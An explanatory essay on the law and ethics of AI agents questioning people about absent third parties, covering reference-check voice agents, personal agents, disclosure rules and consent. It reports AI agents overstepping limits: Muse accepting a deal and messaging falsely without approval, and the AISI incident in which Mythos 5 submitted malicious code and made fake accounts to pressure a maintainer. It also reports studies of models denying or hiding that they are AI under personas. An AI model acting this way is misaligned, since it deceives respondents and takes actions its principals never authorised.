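# How AI agents should behave when they question people about someone who is absent

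## Who is involved when an AI agent asks one person about another

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites, sending emails or making phone calls. Some tasks require facts about a person that only other people have. An employer may want to know how an applicant behaved in her last job, or a landlord may want to know whether a prospective tenant was quiet and paid on time. Either can now have an agent call or write to someone who knows the person and ask. The person being asked about takes no part in the exchange and may never hear of it.

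People asked each other about absent third parties long before AI agents existed. Employers check references, debt collectors call debtors' relatives, and police officers interview witnesses. Each of these practices has developed its own laws and professional habits. Researchers have hardly studied what happens when an AI agent asks the questions, so most of the useful evidence comes from these older practices, and applying it to agents requires inference.

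### The four parties

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The *agent* asks the questions. The *respondent* is the person who answers them, and the *subject* is the absent person the questions are about.

A principal can learn things that aren't in any document, such as whether an applicant was patient with difficult colleagues. But a wrong answer hurts the principal too, since it may lead an employer to hire someone unsuitable or turn away someone good. The principal may also be held accountable for whatever the agent says while asking.

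The agent has no job or friendship at risk in the call, although its developer and the company that deploys it could face legal claims or damage to their reputations. The agent matters because it makes choices. When a principal types "find out what she was like to work with", the agent has to decide whom to contact, how much to explain, which questions to ask and when to stop.

Respondents usually get little for their time beyond the satisfaction of helping someone or warning against them. A candid answer can end a friendship and, in bad cases, lead to a lawsuit. Respondents also have to judge who is really asking, which is hard when all they have is an unfamiliar voice on the phone.

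The subject usually has the most at stake, since a job, a home or a relationship may depend on what the respondent says. The inquiry can also help the subject. An applicant with a good record wants her old manager to say so, and a reference that never arrives can keep her out of work. But the subject has no part in the conversation that decides the outcome. Outsiders may also have a stake. Small children cannot check the past of the people who look after them, which is much of the reason for asking frank questions about a nursery worker.

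### What companies already sell

Reference checking by phone is the clearest commercial example. Bright Horizons, an American child-care company, requires two to four professional references for each caregiver it hires, depending on the state. A background-check firm obtains most of them, but roughly 15% of its checks fail, and Bright Horizons had a team of coordinators chasing those referees by hand. *Scaling Reference Checks with AI* (Keel, 2026) describes how the company then turned to a voice agent from Phenom, which sells recruitment software. Phenom had designed the agent to screen applicants, which, like reference checking, requires a fixed set of questions, a recording and some way to flag worrying answers.

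The referee first learns by email that the applicant has listed them, that they will speak to a virtual agent and that the system records the call. They can talk at once or book a time. The agent, which Bright Horizons named Joey, works through questions that the company's staff wrote from their existing scoring guide for caregiver references. Joey can also ask follow-up questions, such as asking for context if a referee indicates that the applicant's attendance was inconsistent. The software then transcribes and summarises the answers and attaches them to the applicant's profile, where a recruiter can replay the flagged answers without hearing the whole call.

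Keel wrote the article for Phenom's own website, so it is evidence of little beyond what Phenom sells. The savings it describes, including a 50% cut in the time spent chasing references, are projections, because the service went live on the day Bright Horizons presented it. Keel gives no figures on how many referees refuse to talk to Joey, or on whether those who do talk are more or less frank than they would be with a coordinator.

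Enginehire, whose software agencies use to manage job candidates, leaves more to the customer. According to Enginehire's *Set Up and Use AI Reference Checker*, the customer chooses a voice, types a script with placeholders for the names of the candidate, the referee and the agency, and clicks a button beside the referee's entry to start the call. A recording and a transcript then appear on the candidate's profile. The steps don't cover telling the referee that the caller is an AI or asking permission to record, though an agency may well write both into its script.

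Personal agents bring the same ability to private life. In September 2026, Meta launched one, Muse, for people aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It can shop, plan trips and send emails for its user (Bell, *Meta reveals its AI agent*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI launched Dots, which OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each Dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser and works with over 4,000 apps, and its user can reach it through workplace chat services such as Slack (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). It can also send email if it has access to the user's accounts (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Individual users at first needed OpenAI's Pro subscription, but on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the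 cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). Users can change settings to restrict what a Dot does without approval (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

An agent that can read a user's contacts and write from the user's account needs only an instruction to question people about someone they know, though Keverenge does not describe this use.

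An incident with Muse shows one way such messages can go wrong. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let the agent sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Muse struck a deal with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, all without his knowledge. Robb had granted an "always allow" permission and, according to KSL's article of the same title, had included his address in a template for replies to buyers. But he had expected the agent to check with him before it accepted an offer.

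This is a single case about a keyboard, so it can't show how often agents make mistakes, but two of its features would carry over to questions about people. The message went out under Robb's name, so the buyer may well have thought he was dealing with Robb, and it contained a false statement that Robb had neither written nor seen. Personal agents also affect outsiders other than respondents. The privacy researcher Veronica Rivera pointed out to Grantham-Philips that an agent that reads its user's inbox reads what friends and family sent. It may therefore hold material on people who have never used an agent.

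### Two cases

Suppose Dana has applied for a job at a nursery. She has named Lee, her former manager, as a reference, and she knows that the nursery's AI agent will phone Lee. The agent calls and asks when Dana worked for Lee, whether she was reliable and how she behaved with the children. The nursery's recruiter reads the result and decides whether to hire Dana.

In the other case, a user has recently started dating a man. The user tells a personal agent to message some of the man's friends, ask what he is like and whether there is anything to worry about, and keep this secret from him. He has not agreed to this, no licensing rule calls for it, and his friends have no reason to expect the message.

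Either the nursery's inquiry or the user's could be proper or improper. The user may have a serious reason to ask, such as a fear of violence, and the man's friends may know something relevant. The nursery's agent could ask Lee a question that no careful recruiter would ask. The cases differ in what the subject knows, how far custom has settled what a respondent should expect, and whether the principal is an organisation with procedures or a private person.

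### How asking people differs from searching records

An agent could search court records, news reports or social media for facts about Dana or the new partner without contacting anyone. That raises privacy problems, and asking people adds others.

Asking a question gives information away. When the agent rings Lee, Lee learns that Dana is looking for work and where she has applied. That does little harm if Dana left long ago and chose Lee as a referee, but if Lee were still her manager, the call could endanger her job. The partner's friends learn that somebody is checking up on him, and a question about whether he has "ever been aggressive" may make them wonder why anyone would ask. Searches can leave traces too, since some databases log who consulted them, but the subject's friends and colleagues don't find out about an ordinary search of a public record.

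A respondent also has interests, and questioning can alter what they remember. Lee may want to help Dana, may still be annoyed that she left, or may worry about legal trouble and say as little as possible. One of the partner's friends may be a former girlfriend. Records can be biased too, because somebody wrote them, but people, unlike a court file, sometimes change their account depending on who is asking. Psychologists who study eyewitnesses have found that the wording of a question can affect both the answer and what the witness later remembers. Their experiments mostly concern events such as accidents, so applying the finding to a manager's memory of an employee is an inference, but a plausible one, particularly when the manager is recalling small incidents from years ago.

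A human recruiter who words a question badly in one conversation may word it better in the next. If an agency writes a badly worded question into a script like Enginehire's, the software will repeat it to every referee it calls. It will also repeat a well-worded question to every referee, which may be the best argument for letting agents do the asking.

Finally, the subject is not there to correct mistakes. Suppose Lee tells the agent that Dana was often late in her last spring. The agent asks for context, as Joey would, and Lee says that she seemed to have lost interest. Dana could have explained that she was attending hospital appointments and that Lee's deputy had approved the late starts. Lee may never have known this or may have forgotten it, so even skilful follow-up questions will not reveal it. An error in a written record can also go unnoticed, but the record remains, and its subject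 can in principle obtain and challenge it. The subject of a spoken remark can do this only if somebody has recorded it. The agent may do better here than a human caller, because a recording preserves Lee's own words, whereas a recruiter might have jotted down "poor timekeeping". But this does not help Dana if she cannot see the transcript or if the recruiter reads only the summary.

### Contextual integrity

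The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, developed in a 2004 article and later in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), offers one way to judge whether an inquiry is acceptable. Nissenbaum ties privacy to the settings in which people share information, whereas many people think of it as secrecy or as control over their own information. For example, patients tell doctors about their symptoms and employees tell managers why they need a day off, and each setting has norms about where that information may go next. Whether a flow of information respects privacy depends on whether it fits the norms of its setting.

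Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information passes (for example, in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because a law requires it). The call to Lee contains at least two flows, because the agent has to reveal something to ask its question.

| Parameter | The agent's question | Lee's answer |
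|---|---|---|
| Sender | The nursery, through its agent | Lee |
| Recipient | Lee | The nursery's recruiter, through the agent |
| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Type of information | That Dana has applied to the nursery and named Lee as a referee | Her dates of employment, reliability and conduct with children |
| Transmission principle | Dana knows about the call and supplied Lee's name for it | Lee answers voluntarily, for use in this hiring decision |

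Both flows fit what people generally expect of a reference. Changing a single entry can make a flow violate those expectations. If Lee mentions that Dana was being treated for depression, the sender and recipient are the same, but the information is now of a type that a former manager ordinarily shouldn't pass on. If the nursery later gives the transcript to another employer, the recipient is new and the transmission principle no longer holds, even though everything in the transcript is harmless.

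For the new partner, the problem is mostly with the transmission principle. His friends know about his past because he told them or because they were there, and friends commonly treat such knowledge as private among themselves. The user's agent asks them to share it with someone he has chosen not to tell, or has not told yet. A friend who does so may still be right to, if the user is in danger. Nissenbaum's theory allows for this, because it favors established norms by default but lets a new practice override them when it better serves the values and purposes of the setting.

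The theory is harder to apply where norms have not had time to form, and there is little settled custom about AI callers. The table includes the agent in the entries for sender and recipient, as if it were a telephone line between Lee and the recruiter, but Lee might see it differently. A company that supplies the agent may also store the recording, which would make the company another recipient. A manager who is happy to talk to a recruiter about a former colleague may be more guarded with software that stores every word. Whether Lee's answer is voluntary, and given only for this decision, depends on what Lee knows about the caller when the conversation starts.

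## What the agent must tell the person it questions

When Lee answers the phone, all Lee has is a voice and perhaps a number. The agent has to supply everything else Lee needs to decide whether to talk: that it is an AI, whom it is calling for and why, who will see the answers, whether it wants to record the call, and that Lee may refuse or ask for a person instead. Legislators in some places have addressed some of these points, but usually with salespeople, fraudsters or robocallers in mind, so their rules often don't cover a call about a former employee.

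### Saying that the caller is an AI

The European Union has the broadest rule. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to design those systems so that people who deal with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force a few days earlier postponed the deadlines for systems the Act classes as high-risk but did not change this date, as the law firm COBALT points out.

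Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent on the phone should state at the start that it is an AI, for example with "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone is not enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant", which also describes human staff. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of an inadequate notice. One clear statement is usually enough, but the agent must repeat it if respondents ask what they are talking to or seem confused about it.

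A provider may skip the notice when it is obvious that the caller is an AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have "almost no doubt left", so an agent that speaks fluently on the phone would rarely qualify. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, so a nursery or a landlord cannot rely on it. Providers who break the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

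Because the duty falls on the provider, a vendor in the EU can't leave the disclosure to whoever writes the script, as Enginehire's setup steps appear to. The duty also applies when someone uses an agent for purely personal purposes, because the Act exempts that person from the obligations it places on users but doesn't exempt the provider. If someone in the EU sends an agent to question a new partner's friends, the agent must still tell them it is an AI. The duty doesn't apply if the agent only drafts the message and the user properly reviews and sends it. If Matt Robb had sold his keyboard in the EU, Muse's "Yep, I'm here!" would not have qualified for that exception, because he never saw the message.

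All this is the Commission's reading of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) cites California's bot law, in force since 2019, as a mandate similar to the EU's, but it is much narrower. It bans using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to get them to buy or sell something or to influence their vote. The nursery is not selling Lee anything or trying to influence a vote, so the ban would not apply. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account, which would leave out most phone calls.

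Newer state laws mostly protect customers. Utah's 2024 law, which the legislature narrowed in 2025, requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so when the customer clearly asks. In some sensitive exchanges, members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked. Maine's 2025 law bans businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they give clear notice that it is not. A referee is not the nursery's customer, so neither law is likely to cover Lee.

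### Whether models admit it when asked

A vendor can write the opening line in advance, but it has less control over the answer the model improvises when Lee later asks, "Sorry, is this a real person?"

Gausen and colleagues, who work for the UK government, tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when asked. They first asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 replies in five languages. They then put the direct questions from these replies to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model had a role to play, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instructions about disclosing its identity. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. When the researchers added a single instruction discouraging disclosure, even the best models fell below 30%. The test included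 GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation in the answers than the choice of model did (26% versus 18% in text, and 37% versus 10% in speech). So a vendor whose agent answered "Are you an AI?" honestly in a few tests still knows little about what the agent will tell Lee.

People asked directly in only 31% of the replies. In others, they asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") or gave the speaker a task, and in 37% they did not probe at all. An agent that discloses only on request would leave most people uninformed, which is a strong practical reason to disclose first.

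A model is less likely to disclose that it is an AI when its prompt gives it a human career. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen models questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" With no persona, or with a prompt describing it as an AI assistant, a model acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When the prompt made the model a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner or a classical musician, the figure fell to 36.2%, and some models described surgical residencies they had never done. These questions did not ask outright whether the speaker was an AI, so failing to mention it is less serious than denying it. But Lee may well ask a similar question, such as how long the caller has worked in recruitment.

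Diep also tried to fix the neurosurgeon prompt. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while telling the model to always prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A customer who wants a friendly caller can give the agent a name, as Bright Horizons did with Joey, but should not give it a made-up human background, such as fifteen years' experience in human resources.

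### For whom the agent asks, and why

Lee will want to know whom the agent works for at least as much as whether it is an AI. The European Commission holds that agents must disclose that they are artificial and also "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that people can tell who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. Article 50(1) mentions only the artificial nature, so a provider that failed to name the principal could argue that the Commission's reading goes beyond the text.

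If the Commission is right, an agent acting for the user who is checking up on her new partner would have to give her name to his friends, any of whom might tell him. That seems fair if she is merely curious, but it could put her in danger if she is afraid of him, and the Commission makes no exception for this. Outside the EU, the agent could tell the friend that it is acting for someone who does not want to be named. The friend can then decide whether to answer on those terms, which would not be possible if the agent gave a made-up name.

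In the United States, the telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires a call that uses an artificial voice to begin with the name of the business or person responsible for it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling did not require callers to say that they are using AI, but the FCC proposed that requirement later that year.

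European data protection law also requires an organisation that collects personal data from someone to tell them who it is, why it wants the data, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. Lee's voice and opinions are data about Lee as well as about Dana, so Lee is entitled to this information. The law exempts purely personal activity, so it might not apply to the dating user.

Telling Lee that the questions are "for a job looking after small children" gives about the right amount of detail, because it explains why the agent will ask about patience and not about sales figures. If stating the purpose would harm the absent person, as when the caller is collecting a debt, the agent has to say less, but it should still not invent a purpose.

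Obtaining information by giving a false identity or purpose is called *pretexting*. It became notorious in the United States in 2006, when news broke that investigators working for Hewlett-Packard had posed as board members and journalists to get their phone records. Within months, Congress made it a federal crime to obtain phone records this way. A 1999 statute bans the use of false statements to get customers' information from banks. Both laws protect records that institutions hold, so neither would stop an agent from ringing someone's old boss, claiming to be from a university's alumni office, and asking what that person was like. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue businesses for deceptive practices in general, but it rarely pursues a private individual who lies to a friend's old boss. In Britain, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the consent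 of the organisation that controls them, which covers callers who trick a company's staff into reading out its files.

An agent may use a pretext even when its principal hasn't ordered one. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running an evaluation of hacking skills with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. During the evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Nobody had authorized this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

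AISI's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

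A hacking test is very different from a reference call, and an agent told to ask eight questions has little reason to invent an identity. The incident is more relevant to open-ended instructions such as "find out whatever you can about him", where respondents may refuse and the agent has to find a way around their refusal. A model's answer that impersonation is wrong is poor evidence that it won't impersonate someone in that situation.

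### Recording, and what happens to the answers

Federal law in the United States lets one party to a call record it without telling the other. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent, at least for confidential conversations. The agent can't tell from Lee's number where Lee is, and California's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the state's law applied to calls a brokerage in Georgia had recorded with people in California. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation under that law. In Germany, recording someone's private words without permission is a crime. The sensible policy is for an agent to ask everyone for consent before recording starts, wherever they are.

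This may be more complicated if another company supplies the agent. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a claim against Google over its call-centre software to go ahead, on the theory that a supplier able to use the conversations for its own purposes is an outside listener, not just a tool of its customer. If courts accept that theory, telling Lee that "the nursery" would like to record may not be enough, and the agent would have to mention the supplier too.

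Lee might agree to talk but not to be recorded. A human recruiter can stop taking notes, but a voice agent has to process Lee's speech to reply, and many systems do so by first turning it into text. The agent therefore can't truthfully promise that the software will capture nothing. If nobody will keep the audio or the transcript, the agent can promise that, and it can promise that the recruiter will get only a short note.

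The agent should also tell Lee who will read or hear the answers, how long they will keep them and whether Dana might see them. It should not promise confidentiality unless the principal has confirmed that it can keep the promise, because access rules vary and a court can order disclosure. If an organisation also uses the software to infer emotions from Lee's voice, EU law requires it to tell Lee.

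People seem to need this kind of warning more with a machine than with a person. In an experiment reported in *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. The results confirmed earlier findings that people give chatbots more personal detail than the questions call for. Some participants could edit their transcripts with an AI tool that flagged identifying details. They removed more of these details than the others did, and their answers stayed about as relevant and clear. People who could edit freely without such help sometimes added new disclosures. The participants were talking about themselves, but Lee would be oversharing about Dana, who cannot edit the transcript. It is an open question whether people disclose others' secrets as readily as their own, but reminding Lee that a recruiter will read the transcript takes only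 a few seconds.

### Consent to the call, and the right to refuse

Under a 2024 FCC ruling, an agent that calls an American mobile phone with an AI-generated voice needs the prior consent of the person called, except in emergencies. Dana gave the nursery Lee's number, but she cannot consent for Lee. A 2014 FCC ruling does allow an intermediary to pass on someone's consent, provided that the person actually gave it. If Dana had asked Lee whether the nursery's AI could call, and Lee had said yes, that would probably be enough. If she only typed Lee's number into a form, the nursery could owe $500 for the call, or up to $1,500 if it knowingly broke the rule.

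The rule does not cover calls to ordinary office landlines, and the FCC exempts a limited number of non-sales calls to home lines. In June 2025, the US Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 Act, so a judge could decide that a conversational AI voice isn't "artificial" under the Act. I wouldn't build a product that depends on such a ruling. A company can avoid most of the problem by emailing referees in advance and letting them start the call, as Bright Horizons does, which also gives them time to think.

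Lee can also refuse once the call has begun. Few laws oblige a private person to discuss a former colleague, though some regulated industries, such as British finance, require firms to supply references for certain jobs. Respondents may not realise they are free to decline, particularly if the caller sounds official, so the agent should tell them. Article 50 does not entitle Lee to speak to a human instead, but offering one is still worthwhile because some people will object to the machine rather than the questions. *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewer who called having an AI question a human "very impolite and disrespectful".

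If Lee refuses, the agent should stop asking and record only that Lee declined. Many employers allow managers to confirm only the dates someone worked for them, and some people dislike talking to software. If the summary reads "referee unwilling to discuss candidate", the recruiter may suspect something about Dana that Lee never implied.

### What disclosure does to the answers

The best-known experiment on AI disclosure looks discouraging. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not say it was a machine, it sold as much as proficient human staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it said so at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the same bot less knowledgeable and less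 empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later, and among customers with more experience of AI.

Unlike a borrower, Lee is not being asked to risk any money, and in 2019 few people had had a long conversation with a machine. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a more recent field experiment in recruitment, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and the AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers. About 5% of applicants who got the AI ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. But applicants will put up with a lot to get a job, while Lee gains nothing from answering and can hang up.

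There is some evidence that people are more candid with a machine than with a person. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), 239 people talked about their health with an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it reported less fear of opening up, and tried less to make a good impression, than those who believed a person did. Lee might therefore find it easier to tell a machine that Dana was often late. But Lee might equally say less, knowing that the machine keeps every word, which people had less cause to worry about in 2014.

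None of these experiments had people talk about someone else, and none measured how many referees would answer a disclosed AI, or how frankly. A company like Phenom could find out by varying the opening between calls and comparing completion rates. It could vary when the agent mentions the recording, or whether it names the recruiter, without deceiving anyone about whether they are talking to an AI.

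### Whether disclosure can wait

The case for delaying disclosure is stronger than it first appears. The interviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study thought it ethically necessary to disclose AI involvement, but feared that doing so would damage rapport and trust. There were only 17 of them, mostly novices, and they gave their opinions after a session in which a researcher played the interviewee. Still, Luo's customers reacted as these interviewers feared. And if Lee hangs up out of prejudice against machines, Dana loses a reference she wanted for a reason that has nothing to do with her.

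The usual reply is that Lee can't really consent to a conversation without knowing who is asking. This is convincing when the agent lies about its principal. If it says it is calling for the nursery but is working for Dana's former boyfriend, Lee has helped someone Lee never agreed to help. The reply is less obviously convincing when the agent is honest about the nursery, the purpose and the recording, and hides only that it is a machine. Lee has then helped the people Lee meant to help, and a call-centre worker reading the same script would have collected the same answers. A defender of delaying that disclosure could say that nothing Lee cares about has changed.

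Luo's result is the best evidence both for delaying disclosure and against that defence. People evidently care whether a caller is a bot, because being told changed what they did so much. They underestimated the bot's ability, but people are entitled to turn down a call for bad reasons, and a caller who hides a fact because it might make them hang up takes that decision away from them.

I think an agent asking for a reference should say that it is an AI in its first sentence, which is easy to do. If it waits until the end and then offers to delete everything, Lee can control whether anyone uses the answers, but has already spent ten minutes telling a machine about Dana's weaknesses. Lee might also be irritated enough to withdraw a good reference, which would hurt Dana even though she had no part in the deception.

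The agent has to say immediately that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. It can give the other details more gradually, as long as it finishes before the first question about Dana. Any caller, human or AI, who opens with a privacy notice will put people off. The fine print can go in an email beforehand.

### An opening for the call to Lee

Someone else may answer Lee's phone, so the agent should not mention Dana until it knows whom it has reached:

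> "Hello, this is an AI assistant calling for Brook Lane Nursery. Am I speaking to Lee Morgan?"

If Lee says yes, it can go on:

> "Dana Reyes has applied for a job looking after small children at the nursery, and she named you as a reference. I have eight questions about her work with you, which should take about ten minutes. I'd like to record your answers. The nursery's recruiter, Priya Shah, will get the recording and a written summary, and the nursery will delete both after six months. Dana may be able to see what you tell me. You don't have to answer anything, and if you'd rather talk to Priya, I'll ask her to ring you. Are you happy to talk to me now, and may I record?"

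This takes less than a minute. The last sentence contains two questions, so a plain "yes" is ambiguous. The agent should check that the person has agreed to be recorded before it switches the recorder on.

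## Notice to the absent person, and when consent is needed

Lee can ask the agent questions, refuse to answer or hang up, but Dana and the new partner can't, so their protection has to come from outside the conversation. They might be owed notice, consent or a chance to answer. Notice means telling the subject that somebody is asking, or has asked, about them. Consent means letting the subject prevent the questioning. A chance to answer means telling the subject what people said before anybody acts on it.

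Notice, consent and a chance to respond protect the absent person in different ways. If Dana knows that the nursery will call Lee, she can mention that Lee may not know about her hospital appointments. If the nursery needs her consent, she can stop its agent from calling a current boss who doesn't know she is job-hunting. Neither notice nor consent helps her if Lee complains about her lateness and the recruiter rejects her without mentioning it. To respond, she has to hear the complaint before the recruiter decides. An inquiry can also be proper without one of the three. A harassment investigator doesn't need the accused manager's consent, but should hear his side before he loses his job.

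### Interview-based reports in American law

The United States has regulated some of these inquiries since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The Act covers *consumer reports*, in which a *consumer reporting agency* supplies information about someone's finances, character, reputation or way of life to help somebody decide whether to give that person a loan, insurance, a job or a home. A report based even partly on interviews with people who know the subject is an *investigative consumer report*, and extra rules apply to it.

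A call from a voice agent very probably counts as an interview. The FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011), a non-binding staff summary, says interviews can take place by post, telephone or electronic means. The content of the questions matters more than the medium. FTC staff do not regard a conversation as an interview if a screening firm asks Lee only to confirm Dana's job title and dates, but they do if the firm asks how well she worked or whether anyone disciplined her. If Lee volunteers an opinion during a call about dates, the report becomes investigative only if the firm includes that opinion.

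A firm that uses a voice agent could fall under that last rule without meaning to. A human caller who wanted only dates would probably ignore Lee's aside about Dana's moods. Software that attaches the whole transcript to Dana's file would pass the aside on, and the firm would then have supplied an investigative report.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports* requires whoever orders an investigative report to notify the subject in writing no later than three days after requesting it, so the notice can arrive after the interviews are over. A human investigator might need several days to reach a referee, but an agent can call all of them within an hour. An employer that wants the notice to be of any use to Dana should send it before the first call.

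Dana can then write back and ask about the "nature and scope" of the investigation, and the employer normally has five days to reply. FTC staff expect the reply to describe the types of questions asked and the types of people interviewed, and to give the agency's name and address. It need not name the people or include the report. The staff thought a blank copy of the agency's report form would be enough. A blank form wouldn't cover the follow-up questions that an agent like Joey makes up as it goes, so the employer should also explain what the agent may follow up on.

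The Act protects job applicants more strongly than tenants. Before an employer orders any consumer report on Dana, it must tell her about the report in a document that contains almost nothing else, and she must agree in writing. The rules are looser for some trucking jobs. A landlord who orders a report on someone applying for a flat doesn't need the applicant's written agreement.

Dana's signature gives her less control than it appears to. It can cover every later report for as long as she works there, if the form clearly says so. The Act doesn't stop an employer from turning away an applicant who won't sign, and it doesn't limit the inquiry to people Dana has named. FTC staff describe an investigator who begins with the applicant's contacts and moves on to others whose names come up, so Dana may have authorised a call to Lee's deputy without expecting one.

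A job applicant gets her chance to respond after the report is written. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that intends to reject her because of the report must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. The Act sets no waiting period, but FTC staff say the employer must allow a reasonable time before rejecting her. The agency that prepared the report must also corroborate damaging claims from interviews, unless the person interviewed was the best possible source.

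### When a software vendor counts as a reporting agency

None of these duties applies if the nursery's own recruiter calls Lee, because the Act regulates reports from outside agencies. It covers the references Bright Horizons gets from a background-check firm, which are most of them, but it did not cover the calls its coordinators made themselves, even if they asked the same questions. It is less clear whether the Act covers Joey.

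A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply reports on them to others. The FTC staff give the example of employment screening services that check references. They exclude a company that only sells software its customers use to process reports, and a courier that delivers records without knowing or keeping their contents.

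Phenom could argue that it only sells software, since Bright Horizons writes the questions and receives the answers, and Joey just relays them. But Joey also collects the answers from the referee, and Phenom's software condenses them and flags the worrying ones, which looks very much like gathering and evaluating. This objection seems stronger when the vendor runs the calls and stores the results on its own servers than when the customer runs everything itself. The staff's examples can't settle the question because they were written in 2011, long before anyone sold a product like Joey.

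Regulators still haven't settled whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers get from outside companies. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares responsibility for the Act, warned employers that these could be consumer reports. It withdrew the warning in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, whose software scores candidates for employers, arguing that the company is a consumer reporting agency.

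Recruitment agencies that use a tool like Enginehire's have a further reason for care, because the Act exempts their reports only if they notify the candidate and get consent first. A nursery can avoid the legal uncertainty by doing the same. Getting Dana's written agreement and showing her the report before rejecting her takes little effort, and she deserves as much if a human recruiter makes the call.

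### The Vail letter and misconduct investigations

In April 1999, FTC staff concluded in the Vail letter, a reply to a lawyer of that name, that outside investigators of workplace sexual harassment were consumer reporting agencies and that their findings were most likely investigative consumer reports. According to *Lifting The Vail*, a FindLaw article for employers, this meant that an employer had to get the accused employee's written permission before ordering the report, notify him within three days, and explain the nature and scope of the investigation if he asked. The employer also had to give him an unredacted copy of the report before disciplining him.

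Taken literally, this allowed a suspected harasser to veto an outside investigation of himself. It also gave him time to destroy evidence or pressure witnesses, who might refuse to talk if they knew he would read the report. An employer could avoid these duties by using its own staff, but an outsider is often better when the accused is senior, because colleagues may fear him or owe him favours. FindLaw suggested getting all employees to consent in advance to any future investigation. Even then, the employer would have had to tell the accused within three days.

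Congress changed the rule in 2003. Reports made solely to investigate suspected misconduct at work, or breaches of the law or of the employer's written policies, no longer count as consumer reports, as long as they go only to the employer and a few other permitted recipients. The employer does not have to notify the accused person or get his consent. If it punishes him because of the report, it must give him a summary of the report, but the summary does not have to name the witnesses.

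This fixed the problem but arguably took away more than necessary. Secrecy protects evidence during the interviews. Once they are over, there is usually little reason not to tell the accused what he is supposed to have done, yet the Act entitles him to a summary only after he has been punished. An employer can do more than the Act requires. If it has an agent question the accused's colleagues, the agent should state plainly in its report that nobody has yet put the allegations to him.

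### Notice under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally requires notice and treats consent as only one of several grounds for using personal data.

Article 14 of the GDPR applies when an organisation gets data about someone from another source. The organisation must give that person much the same information as it must give Lee, along with what kinds of data it has and where they came from. An American employer can describe its inquiry to Dana without naming Lee, but a European one would normally have to identify Lee as the source. Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, but it exempts references given in confidence.

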